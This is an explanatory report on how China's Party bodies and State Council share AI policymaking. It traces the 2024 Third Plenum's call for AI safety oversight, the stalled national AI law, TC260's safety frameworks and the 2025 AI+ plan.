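# How China's Communist Party and State Council divide the work of AI policy

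## How the Party leads the State Council

The Chinese Communist Party and the State Council, China's central government, share the work of making national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The premier heads the State Council, and the ministries sit under it. Broadly, the Party decides and the government carries out its decisions, and Chinese law now comes close to prescribing that arrangement. But many leaders hold office in both, and some agencies belong to both. Party documents also have no rank in the legal order, so the state has to turn a Party decision into a legal rule before companies must obey it. Much of this happens in secret. Often the only public record of a leadership meeting is the readout, an official news report that may run to a few paragraphs, and outsiders have to infer the rest.

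### Two hierarchies and what ties them together

The Party holds a national congress every five years. In practice, the Central Committee ranks above the congress. It has about 200 full members and meets in plenums, and the Party issues its highest decisions in the committee's name. Between plenums, the Politburo, a group of about two dozen leaders, runs the Party. Its inner core is the Standing Committee, which has seven members according to *Appendix A*, a guide to China's government structure from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. Xi Jinping leads the Party as general secretary.

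The National People's Congress' *Organic Law of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (2024) makes the State Council formally responsible to the Congress, the national legislature, and requires it to report its work to that body. The premier directs the State Council, and vice-premiers and state councillors each oversee part of its business. Major matters go to a plenary meeting of all members or to a smaller executive meeting of the premier, vice-premiers, state councillors and secretary-general. Each minister is responsible for a ministry and signs its orders. The word "commission" can confuse newcomers because it appears in the names of both some ministries and several powerful Party bodies.

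Three things tie the hierarchies together: leaders with posts in both, Party committees inside the ministries, and central commissions above them.

Xi is the clearest example of a leader with posts in both the Party and the state. He is general secretary of the Party, president of the state and chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to the Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*. Leaders below him also hold posts in both. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a 2026 map of the AI bureaucracy, Ding Xuexiang sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, serves as executive vice-premier and chairs the Party's commission for science and technology. He Lifeng is a Politburo member and a vice-premier, and also runs the office of the Party's commission for the economy. Outsiders can rarely tell in which capacity such a leader approves a plan.

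Each ministry has a Party group. The regulations that govern these groups, the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央印发《中国共产党党组工作条例》* (2019), define them as leadership bodies that the Party sets up within state organs and other non-Party organisations. A Party group must obey the Party organisation that approved its creation, which for a ministry is the Central Committee. A ministry therefore answers both to the premier and, through its Party group, directly to the Central Committee. The regulations also require the group to act within the constitution and the law, and to coordinate its leadership with the statutory duties of the ministry's management. In an accompanying notice carried by the state news agency Xinhua, the Central Committee told Party groups to treat its decisions as the premise of their work.

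Top leaders chair the Party's central commissions, each of which sets and coordinates policy in one field across Party and government. The Party has never published a list of them. *Divergent Implications for Xi's Power From New Party Regulations*, an analysis by Hope, Johnson and colleagues from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, gives a likely list of ten, half of them headed by Xi. Their fields include reform, foreign affairs, law, auditing, cyberspace and finance. Two go back in some form to 1958, but most took their present shape under Xi, in reorganisations in 2018 and 2023. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, concluded in *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) that Xi had moved decision-making functions from government bodies to Party bodies of this kind.

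The 2023 round of reorganisation carried the process further. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the Chinese legislature, recorded that on 10 March the National People's Congress approved the plan for reorganising the State Council. The full plan, covering both Party and state, came out on 16 March, after the vote. Zheng reported in *China's new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance* that the plan's last new body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, held its first meeting that July.

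The Party can staff its commissions by borrowing people from the state. The Chinese Communist Party's *《中国共产党工作机关条例（试行）》*, trial regulations on the Party's working bodies, allowed a Party office to merge or share quarters with a state organ that had similar duties, provided the Party committee stayed in charge. The result is one institution with two nameplates. For example, NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) labels the National Academy of Governance, a state body, "same as" the Central Party School. The Central Committee released a revised version of the regulations in December 2025, with what Xinhua's *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies* (2025) described as stricter political requirements.

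Although the commissions are powerful, Hope and colleagues describe them as lacking legal enforcement mechanisms and working outside constitutional constraints. This frees them from outside oversight, but it also makes them depend on ministries and other state bodies whenever a policy needs the force of law.

### The rules that bind the State Council

Two texts spell out the State Council's duties to the Party. The older is the State Council's Working Rules, its internal rules of procedure, which Premier Li Qiang's newly appointed cabinet approved at its first plenary meeting on 17 March 2023. The rules require the State Council to report major matters to the Central Committee. The 2023 version also added clauses on following the Party's instructions closely and dropped provisions on government transparency, according to Zheng's *New work rules for China's State Council*. At the same meeting,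 Li described the government's mission as the "implementation" of Party decisions. Alfred Wu, a public policy scholar in Singapore, told Zheng that Party and cabinet were no longer parallel structures and had become "a clear pyramid with the party on top". Mentions of Xi, a cruder measure, rose from three in the 2018 edition to six in the new one, according to Trivium China's *Party consolidates control over government* (2023).

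The State Council can rewrite its Working Rules at any time, but not the Organic Law, the statute that sets out its structure. The legislature revised that law on 11 March 2024, for the first time since 1982, by a vote of 2,883 to 8 with 9 abstentions. A new Article 3 requires the State Council to uphold the "centralized, unified leadership" of the Central Committee and implement the Committee's decisions and plans, while performing its functions in accordance with the constitution and the law. Article 18 requires each member of the State Council to be loyal to the Central Committee. Article 19 requires the State Council's departments to ensure that the work plans of both the Central Committee and the State Council take effect.

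Observers disagreed about how much had changed. SCMP's *'Two sessions' 2024* (2024) quotes Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of the Central Party School's newspaper, as saying that the era of separation between Party and government was over and that the State Council was "just an arm" for executing Party decisions. According to the article, Deng Xiaoping had pushed to separate Party and government work to prevent the concentration of power seen under Mao Zedong, and the 1987 Party congress included this aim in its report. The effort faltered after the purge of reformers in 1989. In 2017 Wang Qishan, then a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, rejected the idea outright, saying that Party and government had only "a division of functions".

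Changhao (2024), in *NPC 2024*, an annotated translation of the revised State Council Organic Law, argued that Article 3 wrote down the existing relationship between the Party and the State Council and that its significance was "more symbolic than practical". The constitution had named the Party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism since 2018, and in 2019 the Central Committee ordered that the organic laws of state bodies include that leadership. Trivium China's *Revised State Council Organic Law catches up with existing practices* (2024) reached the same conclusion.

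Both camps say the Party dominates the cabinet, and they differ mainly over whether the 2024 vote established that dominance. The chronology favours Changhao and Trivium, since the large transfers of power came in 2018 and 2023, and the cabinet had already cut its meetings from weekly to two or three a month before the law passed. But the revision did make the shift harder to reverse, because a later leadership that wanted a more independent cabinet would have to amend a national statute. The law also contains a commitment to transparent government and requires the State Council to publish what its meetings decide unless the law makes the matter confidential, although the cabinet had cut transparency clauses from its own rules a year earlier.

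### The 2025 regulations on central commissions

The Organic Law requires the State Council to follow the Party, and a further set of rules covers how far the Party's commissions should go in leading. On 30 June 2025 the Politburo, chaired by Xi, reviewed regulations on the Central Committee's "decision-making, deliberative and coordinating institutions", the official name for the central commissions and similar bodies. According to Xinhua's readout, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025), the Politburo wanted these bodies to concentrate on planning, discussing and overseeing major tasks. They should coordinate fully, but must "avoid taking over others' functions or overstepping boundaries".

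At face value, this instruction divides the work between commissions and ministries. A commission sets the direction, gets ministries to work together and checks the results, while the ministries keep their own jobs. The Politburo's decision to give the instruction suggests that some commissions had not kept to this division, though the readout gives no example.

Most commentary was about Xi. Hope and colleagues set out two incompatible readings. In one, Xi remains supreme and is tightening control over the machinery, giving more formal authority to Cai Qi, a close ally who directs the General Office, the Central Committee's main administrative body. In the other, rivals are forcing Xi to follow bureaucratic procedure, and the warning against overstepping is a rebuke to him. Part of their evidence for the second reading is that the readout neither calls Xi the "core" of the Party nor cites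 his thought as a guide. Only two of the same Politburo's 27 earlier readouts had left out both. Those two covered mundane business, however, so the omission is weak evidence. *Xi sparks speculation about power transition*, a report in the Indian newspaper The Hitavada, relayed other theories, including that Xi was delegating routine matters to concentrate on larger ones, or preparing to retire.

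Bill Bishop, who writes a widely read newsletter on Chinese politics, doubted that anyone was checking Xi. In *June Politburo meeting and study session*, Bishop (2025) wrote that the regulations looked more like another mechanism for making sure that Xi's decisions take effect. *Reshaping the State* makes a similar, older academic argument that Party regulations may discipline ordinary officials but have never limited the supreme leader. Xi was still in charge in May 2026, when President Trump came to Beijing for a summit. That counts against talk of an early exit, but it doesn't show whether the regulations strengthened or weakened Xi's control. On either view, the commissions have the same working instruction.

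### Who signs what

Outsiders mostly see this system through its documents, and the first thing to check is who issued them. Many are titled "Opinions", which is misleading because they set goals and assign tasks to lower bodies, which are expected to comply.

| Document | What the signature signals | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee resolution | The Party's highest body has fixed a direction for Party and state alike | Not legislation, but the State Council has a statutory duty to implement it |
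| Joint Opinions of the Central Committee and the State Council | Both hierarchies stand behind the policy at the highest level | Not legislation |
| Joint Opinions of their two General Offices | Both hierarchies again, through their administrative offices | Not legislation |
| State Council Opinions | The cabinet has adopted a programme for ministries and provinces | Not legislation |
| State Council General Office Opinions | The cabinet has consented, and its administrative office gives the instructions | Not legislation |
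| Ministry rules | One department, or several together, have set detailed requirements | Legislation, and legally binding |

The table's rows are in descending order of political weight, but the only documents with the status of legislation are in the last row. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese administrative law, explains in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents* that legislative documents comprise laws, State Council regulations, and the rules of ministries and local governments. Government agencies also issue other "regulatory documents", which by conservative estimates number in the millions. Officials treat these as generally binding even though the statute on lawmaking does not cover them. A court may examine one only as part of a challenge to a government action based on it.

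The State Council's official gazette contains routine examples of the middle rows. The April 2023 gazette has joint Opinions of the two General Offices on the health service, and an issue from that October (State Council, 2023) has the cabinet's own Opinions on inclusive finance. The standard wording for the row below appears in *国务院办公厅关于依托全国一体化政务服务平台建立政务服务效能提升常态化工作机制的意见* (2023), a document on online government services from the General Office of the State Council. The General Office addresses provincial governments and ministries, cites the decisions of the Central Committee and the State Council, and states that it writes with the State Council's consent.

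The table leaves out one important type of document, the administrative regulation, because it carries a different name. It ranks just below a law and above any ministry rule. According to NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* (2025), a document on ordinary civilian matters is an administrative regulation if, and only if, the premier has signed a State Council Order to promulgate it. Cabinet Opinions therefore don't qualify, however grand their language. A proposed regulation first needs a place on the State Council's legislative agenda. An agency then writes a draft, the Ministry of Justice reviews it, and the cabinet usually discusses it before the premier signs the Order. The ministry checks, among other things, whether the draft "strictly implements" the Party's decisions, so Party policy enters the law while officials are still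 drafting it.

Ministries have less room to make rules. Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), a ministerial meeting decides on a rule and the head of the department signs it. Where a matter falls to several departments, they must make a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. The State Council can change or annul a rule it finds inappropriate. A ministry may not add to the obligations of citizens or organisations without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. The law does not list Party resolutions as a basis, so on its text, a ministry that wants to impose duties on companies to carry out a new Party priority must still have one of these legal bases. If none exists, the legislature or the State Council has to provide it.

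### The agencies that matter for AI

Four bodies do most of the central government's work on AI, and Sheehan describes their roles as follows.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and also the office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (CCAC), is the lead author and enforcer of the binding rules on AI.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the State Council's economic planning agency, apparently coordinates AI policy across the ministries, a task the leadership never announced, and leads the work on AI+, the State Council's programme to spread AI through the economy, society and government.
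- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), since 2023 also the home of the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission, advises the leadership on scientific strategy and funds major national projects.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the industry ministry, promotes AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, including standards and testing.

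## The 2024 Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight

A Central Committee traditionally uses the third plenum of its five-year term to announce economic reforms. The present committee held its third plenum in July 2024 and on 18 July adopted the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024) ("the 2024 Resolution"). In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a digest of the passages on technology, Bit Wise counted 300 reform measures and four mentions of AI. In the half-sentence on AI safety, the Central Committee pledged to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The State Council has a statutory duty to implement the Central Committee's decisions, so the task of setting up these systems fell to the government.

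### Where the Resolution mentions AI

Two of the four mentions of AI concern growth and diplomacy. Paragraph 8 lists AI among strategic industries, along with aviation, biomedicine and quantum technology. Another passage names it as a field for international cooperation under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment and infrastructure.

The other two concern control and appear in different chapters. In paragraph 40, part of the chapter on culture, the Central Committee promised better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI. The surrounding sentences deal with online content, public opinion and the protection of minors. Paragraph 51, in the chapter on national security, covers emergencies and accidents, including disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and biosafety. Its last sentence contains the promise on AI safety, along with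 a promise to strengthen cybersecurity.

This placement suggests that the leadership saw two problems. Paragraph 40 treats AI as a source of things people read and watch, and paragraph 51 treats it as a hazard, comparable to a pathogen or an unsafe drug. But the placement is weak evidence, and the Chinese wording makes the distinction less clear. The word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). It occurs twice in the sentence on AI, and the official translation renders it as "security" the first time (in "cybersecurity") and "safety" the second. The text also leaves open how many systems the Central Committee wanted, because the noun *zhidu*, a system or set of rules, has no plural form. The official English has "oversight systems", while other translators use the singular.

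In paragraph 51, the Central Committee specified no agency, law or method of oversight, such as licensing or testing. In paragraph 60, it called for a competent department to take charge of each reform, but the text doesn't identify the department in charge of AI safety. The only deadline is the one for all the reforms, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic in 2029.

The Resolution is more specific elsewhere. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) counted seven laws that the Resolution calls for enacting or amending, on subjects including private business, finance, the environment and corruption abroad. None of them is an AI law. The legislature adopted one of the seven, the law against cross-border corruption, on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). At the same meeting it ratified the agreement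 to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, though it has not yet passed a domestic AI law.

The comparison with the corruption law is a little unfair, because officials had started drafting that law in 2022. Reforms that aren't on the list of seven can also lead to legislation. After the plenum, Shen Chunyao, director of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, said that many of the Resolution's tasks would require new or amended laws, and that the legislature could authorise trials first where there was still little practical experience.

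### How the Party explained the call

Two Party publishing houses, one under the Propaganda Department and one under the Organization Department, compiled a question-and-answer study guide to the Resolution. Question 97 in Interpret: China's partial translation, *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, is why China needs a regulatory system for AI safety.

The passage gave three reasons for oversight. First, AI was developing quickly and might change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, infringe privacy and challenge the norms of international relations, so the state should take preventive action. Second, officials should learn from past cases of "development first, governance later", stop pursuing growth at the expense of safety, and develop and govern AI at the same time. Third, the United States had set AI safety standards, the European Union had written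 regulations and Britain had held a summit, and China should help to lead global governance of AI. (The translation switches between "safety" and "security" throughout, and calls the British event the "AI Security Summit".) The passage explained why the leadership wanted oversight, but not who should provide it or how.

Outside analysts differ mostly in emphasis. Matt Sheehan, whom Bit Wise quotes, called the sentence in paragraph 51 the clearest indication so far that concerns about AI safety had reached China's top leaders and that they intended to act. Outside China, "AI safety" often means preventing extreme risks, such as humans losing control of an AI system. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, agreed that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda. But he read paragraph 51 together with paragraph 40 and a list of AI risks that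 a committee under the CAC published that September. AI competing with humans for control came last on that list, after more familiar worries such as crime and leaks of state secrets. The committee was also concerned about "ideological security", the Party's term for protecting its doctrines from challenge.

The study guide mentions neither loss of control nor forbidden content by name, but its references to "unpredictable" risks and to social stability could cover both, so it doesn't settle the matter. A better clue is that Xi, according to NPC Observer, told the drafters to leave out reforms that were already under way. The CAC already had binding rules on generative AI in 2023, so if the drafters followed the instruction, they meant paragraph 51 to add something to those rules. But NPC Observer found that they did not always follow it, so this only modestly supports a broad reading in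 which control of content is one part of AI safety.

### The AI law that left the agenda

A national AI law would have been the obvious way to carry out the call. The State Council had quietly announced work on one in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the legislature. The 2025 plan, the first after the Resolution, omitted it and referred only to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI. The legal publisher Chambers describes this as a shift away from comprehensive, standalone legislation.

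The State Council's 2026 legislative plan again mentions comprehensive AI legislation, but only in the preface. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the State Council promised in May to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" and to improve rules on data, computing power, algorithms and supply chains. The plan lists 14 bills for submission to the legislature and more than two dozen others in preparation, none of them on AI. An AI law could still be added under a final catch-all category for projects that the Central Committee and the State Council assign.

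Officials raised AI legislation several times in 2026. On 9 March Zhao Leji, the head of the legislature's Standing Committee, promised more research on it, as MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) reported. Justice Minister He Rong made a similar promise three days later, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026). Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, went further on 3 November, telling a press conference that China would speed up "foundational" and comprehensive AI legislation as the main support for a whole system of AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no national law dedicated to AI. Scholars have published proposed texts, the latest from Zhejiang University in October 2026, but the government has not published a draft of its own.

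Wang also indicated what the new rules might contain. According to Phoenix AI Research Institute's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), the government plans safety standards for the whole life cycle of an AI system, and developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. To lighten the burden on companies, there would be transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms can test products under supervision with more room for error.

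One reason for the delay is that Chinese regulators prefer to work piecemeal. China Media Project describes a strategy of "small incisions", meaning narrow standards and guidelines that officials can revise quickly and consider more flexible than a single statute like the EU's AI Act. At a press conference on the government's legislative work in 2026, Vice-Minister of Justice Wu Zeng praised the same approach to lawmaking in general but also promised faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, the news site Huanqiu reported. Trivium China's *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026) calls the result a "patchwork of agency-level rules".

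The State Council put an AI law on its agenda a year before the Central Committee called for oversight, and took it off a year afterwards. This sequence does not fit neatly with the idea that the Party decides and the government then executes, but there is no sign that the State Council was defying the Party. The Central Committee approved the State Council's 2026 plan, according to techieray (2026) in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, a newsletter on AI regulation. The Party's leaders therefore accepted a plan without an AI bill, and they may well have wanted the bill left out.

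### One article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature did put AI into national law on a smaller scale, by adding Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law in an amendment in force since 1 January 2026. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the state is to back AI innovation under this article, but also to tighten ethical oversight, guard against risks and step up "security supervision". Paragraph 51 of the Resolution uses the same Chinese phrase for "security supervision", *anquan jianguan*, so the article nearly repeats the Party's wording.

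Legal 500 expects Article 20 to provide the basis in higher law that ministries need for later rules on AI. The article itself sets no detailed duties for companies and doesn't establish a supervisor, so it gives developers little to comply with until regulators write those rules.

### The Safety Governance Framework

Most of the detail on AI risks has come from the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body under the CAC. In September 2024, less than two months after the plenum, TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, the source of the risk list that Colville discussed. Work on a document of that scope had probably started before the plenum. Colville called the framework a roadmap or even a wishlist, because it is not binding.

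TC260 and CNCERT, a cybersecurity coordination body under the CAC, published version 2.0 in 2025. According to Sheehan, it gives significant attention to extreme risks, including loss of human control. Officials now use its classification of risks as a roadmap for new technical standards. TC260 also set up an AI safety working group, WG9, which leads work on many of these standards. Sheehan expects WG9 to become central to how Chinese authorities understand and handle the risks of the most advanced models. The group's English name, "AI Safety/Security Working Group", includes both meanings of *anquan*.

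TC260 released the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in September during the annual cybersecurity publicity week. It divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and secondary effects. Appendices cover how to grade risks and how to manage AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. In the preface, TC260 warned that AI was beginning to improve itself recursively, and that people might be unable to predict or control its speed and direction. The first version had ended its list of risks with a similar scenario. One of the framework's five principles now includes "preventing loss of control", although TC260 also describes innovation and development as the first priority.

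So the CAC's experts have come to take extreme risks more seriously. That supports the view that the broad reading of AI safety describes Chinese policy in 2026, but it is poor evidence of what the Central Committee meant in 2024. TC260 didn't cite the Resolution in the preface either. Its guiding principle there, to strengthen awareness of risk and keep AI safe and controllable, matches what Xi said at the World AI Conference in July 2026, as quoted in the *People's Daily* essay *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026). Chinese officials tend to cite the leader's most recent instructions, so the omission doesn't show that the Resolution had no influence. But the only evidence for a link between the two documents is their timing and subject matter.

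### The contest over an AI safety institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association also came after the plenum, but it was reportedly a response to events abroad. In 2024 the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, bodies that governments had set up to study and test advanced AI. In Sheehan's account, China didn't want to be left out, and foreign contacts said it would need its own institute even to be considered. Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then pressed the government to create one.

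The bureaucracy debated the idea through the late summer and autumn of 2024, and Sheehan was told that parts of it competed for control of the new body. It eventually settled on an association of existing organisations instead of a single institute. Members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry. The association launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is formally outside the government, although Sheehan and others heard that it comes under the NDRC. It is unclear whether the association has any power beyond what its members already had.

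This account depends on private conversations, and no public document confirms the contest or the NDRC's role. It is plausible because the Central Committee had called for oversight weeks earlier without publicly naming an agency to run it, which left several agencies free to seek the role. The NDRC, the State Council's economic planner, reportedly won, even though the CAC had written most of the binding rules on AI and has direct access to the Party leadership.

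### One system or several

As of December 2026, China has several partial systems for overseeing AI. The CAC enforces binding rules that mainly cover content, TC260 writes voluntary guidance and standards on a much wider range of risks, and the NDRC apparently coordinates policy. No published law or Party document puts one body in charge of AI safety as a whole.

Senior officials also treat the work as unfinished. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September 2026 for quickly establishing a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Chinese officials call for faster progress in almost every policy area, so one speech is weak evidence. But TC260's latest framework also included a section on improving the "top-level design" of AI safety governance, and the NDRC was still promising the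 basic legislation in November.

The Resolution's influence on these measures is hard to measure. The study guide quotes paragraph 51 directly but is only commentary. The NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 invokes the spirit of every plenum since the 2022 Party congress, without singling out the Third. Article 20 shares the Resolution's wording, while the framework and the association share only its subject. Some of these measures would probably exist even if the Resolution had omitted AI safety, since the CAC was regulating AI before the plenum and China had its own reasons for wanting a safety institute.

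The government has made a fair start, with three years left before the deadline, if "oversight systems" is read generously to mean several separate systems. If the Central Committee wanted a single system, the government still has to put an agency in charge of it and pass the law to support it.

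## From the April 2025 Politburo session to the AI+ plan

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, where Xi Jinping told members what he wanted China to do about it. The State Council published its AI+ plan four months later. The AI+ programme was already more than a year old when Xi spoke, which complicates the simple account in which the Party decides and the government executes. The order of the speech and the plan does fit that account, and the two texts share a good deal of wording.

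### The study session

The Politburo holds a study session about every six weeks, usually in the afternoon after a full meeting. An expert lectures on one topic, and Xi then gives a speech. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, Xi's predecessor Hu Jintao introduced the format after becoming general secretary in 2002. Party staff choose the lecturer and work on the talk with them, sometimes through three dress rehearsals. A professor who spoke in 2013 said preparation took more than three months.

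For this reason ChinaTalk sees the sessions as a way for the leader to settle on a view and publicise it, and thinks policies seldom begin there. The sessions can still influence policy. In 2021 the industry ministry quoted one from two years earlier in its guiding opinions on blockchain. The AI session may have been prompted by the Chinese start-up DeepSeek's release, in January 2025, of a model close to the best American ones. If Party staff began preparing then, three months of work would have taken them to April, but the dates are the only evidence for this.

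Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University who has also worked on robotics, gave the lecture. According to Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he explained the topic and made suggestions, and the members held a discussion. Xinhua did not publish the suggestions or any of the discussion.

Most of the readout is a summary of Xi's speech. He wanted China to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, so that it would control the hardware and software its AI runs on. He also wanted a strong focus on applications, with companies leading the research and AI helping to modernise traditional industries. The government was to help through public procurement, taxation, intellectual property policy and education. Xi said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", and he asked for faster work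 on laws, policies and ethical rules, and for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. He ended with international cooperation, especially help for poorer countries.

A readout of this kind is good evidence of what the leadership wanted officials to hear, but poor evidence of what Politburo members thought, whether any of them disagreed, or which of Xi's points came from the lecture. The English versions also differ. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, which sets the Chinese text beside a translation, includes Xi's admission of "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. Georgetown University's English version of the Xinhua text lacks that sentence, which makes Xi sound more confident.

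### What was new

Specialists disagreed about how much of the speech was new, and several wrote for Webster and Loke's forum *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. Helen Toner of Georgetown University found the readout strikingly consistent with earlier Party messages. Xi had not mentioned generative AI, large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most mental tasks. The choice of Zheng, whose field was not booming at the time, seemed to her another sign that the Politburo had little special interest in these developments.

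Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, paid more attention to the passage on risk, which he called Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. He expected new regulation soon. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, agreed that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual. But the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable" dated from the Politburo's first AI session, in 2018, and officials had described similar warning and emergency mechanisms in ethics guidelines in 2021 and in the national emergency plan in February 2025. They thought Xi had put more emphasis on existing policy without changing its direction.

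Wagner and Zhou's reading best fits what has happened since. The State Council repeated Xi's requests on risk within four months, as Singer might have predicted. But it still has no AI bill before the legislature, and most of the detailed safety work has come from a standards body that was already doing it.

The forum's contributors also differed over what China was competing for. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a direct response to American technology controls and the fear of falling behind, and summed up the mood as "game on for AI supremacy". Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought China hoped to win by adopting AI widely, not by racing to AGI. The August plan fits Loke's view better, because its numerical targets are all for the use of AI, not the abilities of models. This is only modest support, since any plan for spreading a technology would probably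 set similar targets, and the government could be pursuing more advanced models through other programmes.

### The AI+ Opinions

Li Qiang chaired the State Council meeting that approved the AI+ plan on 31 July 2025, according to Trivium China's *State Council approves “AI Plus” initiative to boost industry adoption* (2025). The State Council (2025) dated the plan 21 August and released it on 26 August as Opinions addressed to every province and ministry. The document is No. 11 in the 2025 Guo Fa series.

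The plan covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its proposals range from farm drones and industrial software to AI tutors, health assistants, disaster warning and companionship for the elderly. Eight further items deal with what these require, such as better models, data, computing power, skilled people and open-source software.

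The State Council's goal is for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Its goal for 2035, which has no numerical target, is for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

The State Council did not define what the target percentages are percentages of. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* took the first target to mean that more than 70% of people in China would use such products daily. The target could also refer to companies, or to the share of devices on the market. The definition matters because, if a new phone with AI features counts as a smart device, ordinary replacement of old phones would bring the target closer even if no factory or hospital changed how it works.

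The last of the fourteen items covers safety. The State Council named three sources of risk: the difficulty of seeing how models reach their results, hallucinations, and algorithmic bias. It asked for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the same three that Xi had listed. It said oversight should be "inclusive and prudent", a standard phrase for giving new industries room to grow, and should vary with the type and level of risk. Another item covers legislation for the "healthy development" of AI and improvements to the existing security assessment and filing system.

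The State Council told the NDRC to strengthen overall coordination of the plan's execution. This is a public assignment for one programme, whereas the NDRC reportedly holds a wider role across AI policy. No other ministry has a named task in the Opinions. They contain the usual requirement to uphold the Party's leadership throughout, but do not mention any of the Party's commissions.

| Subject | Readout, April 2025 | AI+ Opinions, August 2025 | Comparison |
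|---|---|---|---|
| China's strengths | Data, a complete industrial system, many uses for AI, a huge market | The first three, in the same order | Match |
| Education | AI teaching at every stage and for the whole of society | Almost identical wording | Match |
| Managing risk | Monitoring, warning and emergency response | The same three systems | Match |
| Cooperation abroad | AI as an "international public good"; help for the Global South | The same, with the United Nations as the main channel | Match, with an addition |
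| Chips and software | A central demand, under the heading of self-reliance | Support for both, in an item on computing power | Weaker |
| Numerical targets | None | 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Added |
| Open source | None | A full item | Added |
| Jobs | None | Training, and assessment of the risks to employment | Added |
| Coordinator | None | NDRC | Added |
| Scale of the risks | "Unprecedented" | No such description | Missing |
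| China's weaknesses | Gaps in theory and core technologies | No such admission | Missing |

The matches are too close for coincidence, though some are stock phrases that appear in many documents. The three risk systems are better evidence, because Wagner and Zhou identified that exact combination as new in April, and by August it was in a State Council document. The drafters probably took at least their safety wording from Xi. The original idea may have come from officials or experts at a lower level. ChinaTalk noticed a resemblance to papers that the China AI Safety and Development Association had circulated in Paris that February, including a proposal for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe.

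### Which came first

The rest of the plan goes back further. AI+ is the successor to "Internet Plus", a campaign the government launched in 2015 to bring businesses and services online, with AI as its eleventh item. On 5 March 2024, almost 14 months before the study session, Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) reported that Li had announced AI+ in his first work report as premier, the annual speech presenting the government's plans for the year to the legislature. In the English text of the work report, the Fujian government's *New Initiatives*, AI+ takes up half a sentence on big data and digital industry.

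Li said more in March 2025, when he promised support for the wide use of large AI models and for connected cars, AI phones and computers, and intelligent robots, according to gov.cn's *Chinese robots show skills* (2025). The August plan includes the same products. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* noted that local governments were already working on their own AI+ projects. The published summary of Xi's April remarks does not mention AI+.

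The programme lacked a plan. The Carnegie Endowment, writing before August 2025, called AI+ a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped officials and companies raise resources but did not divide responsibilities among ministries. (Carnegie dates the announcement of AI+ to a Party and government conference on the economy in December 2024, nine months after Li's speech.) The Opinions only partly fixed this, since they name one coordinator and leave everyone else to work out their own responsibilities.

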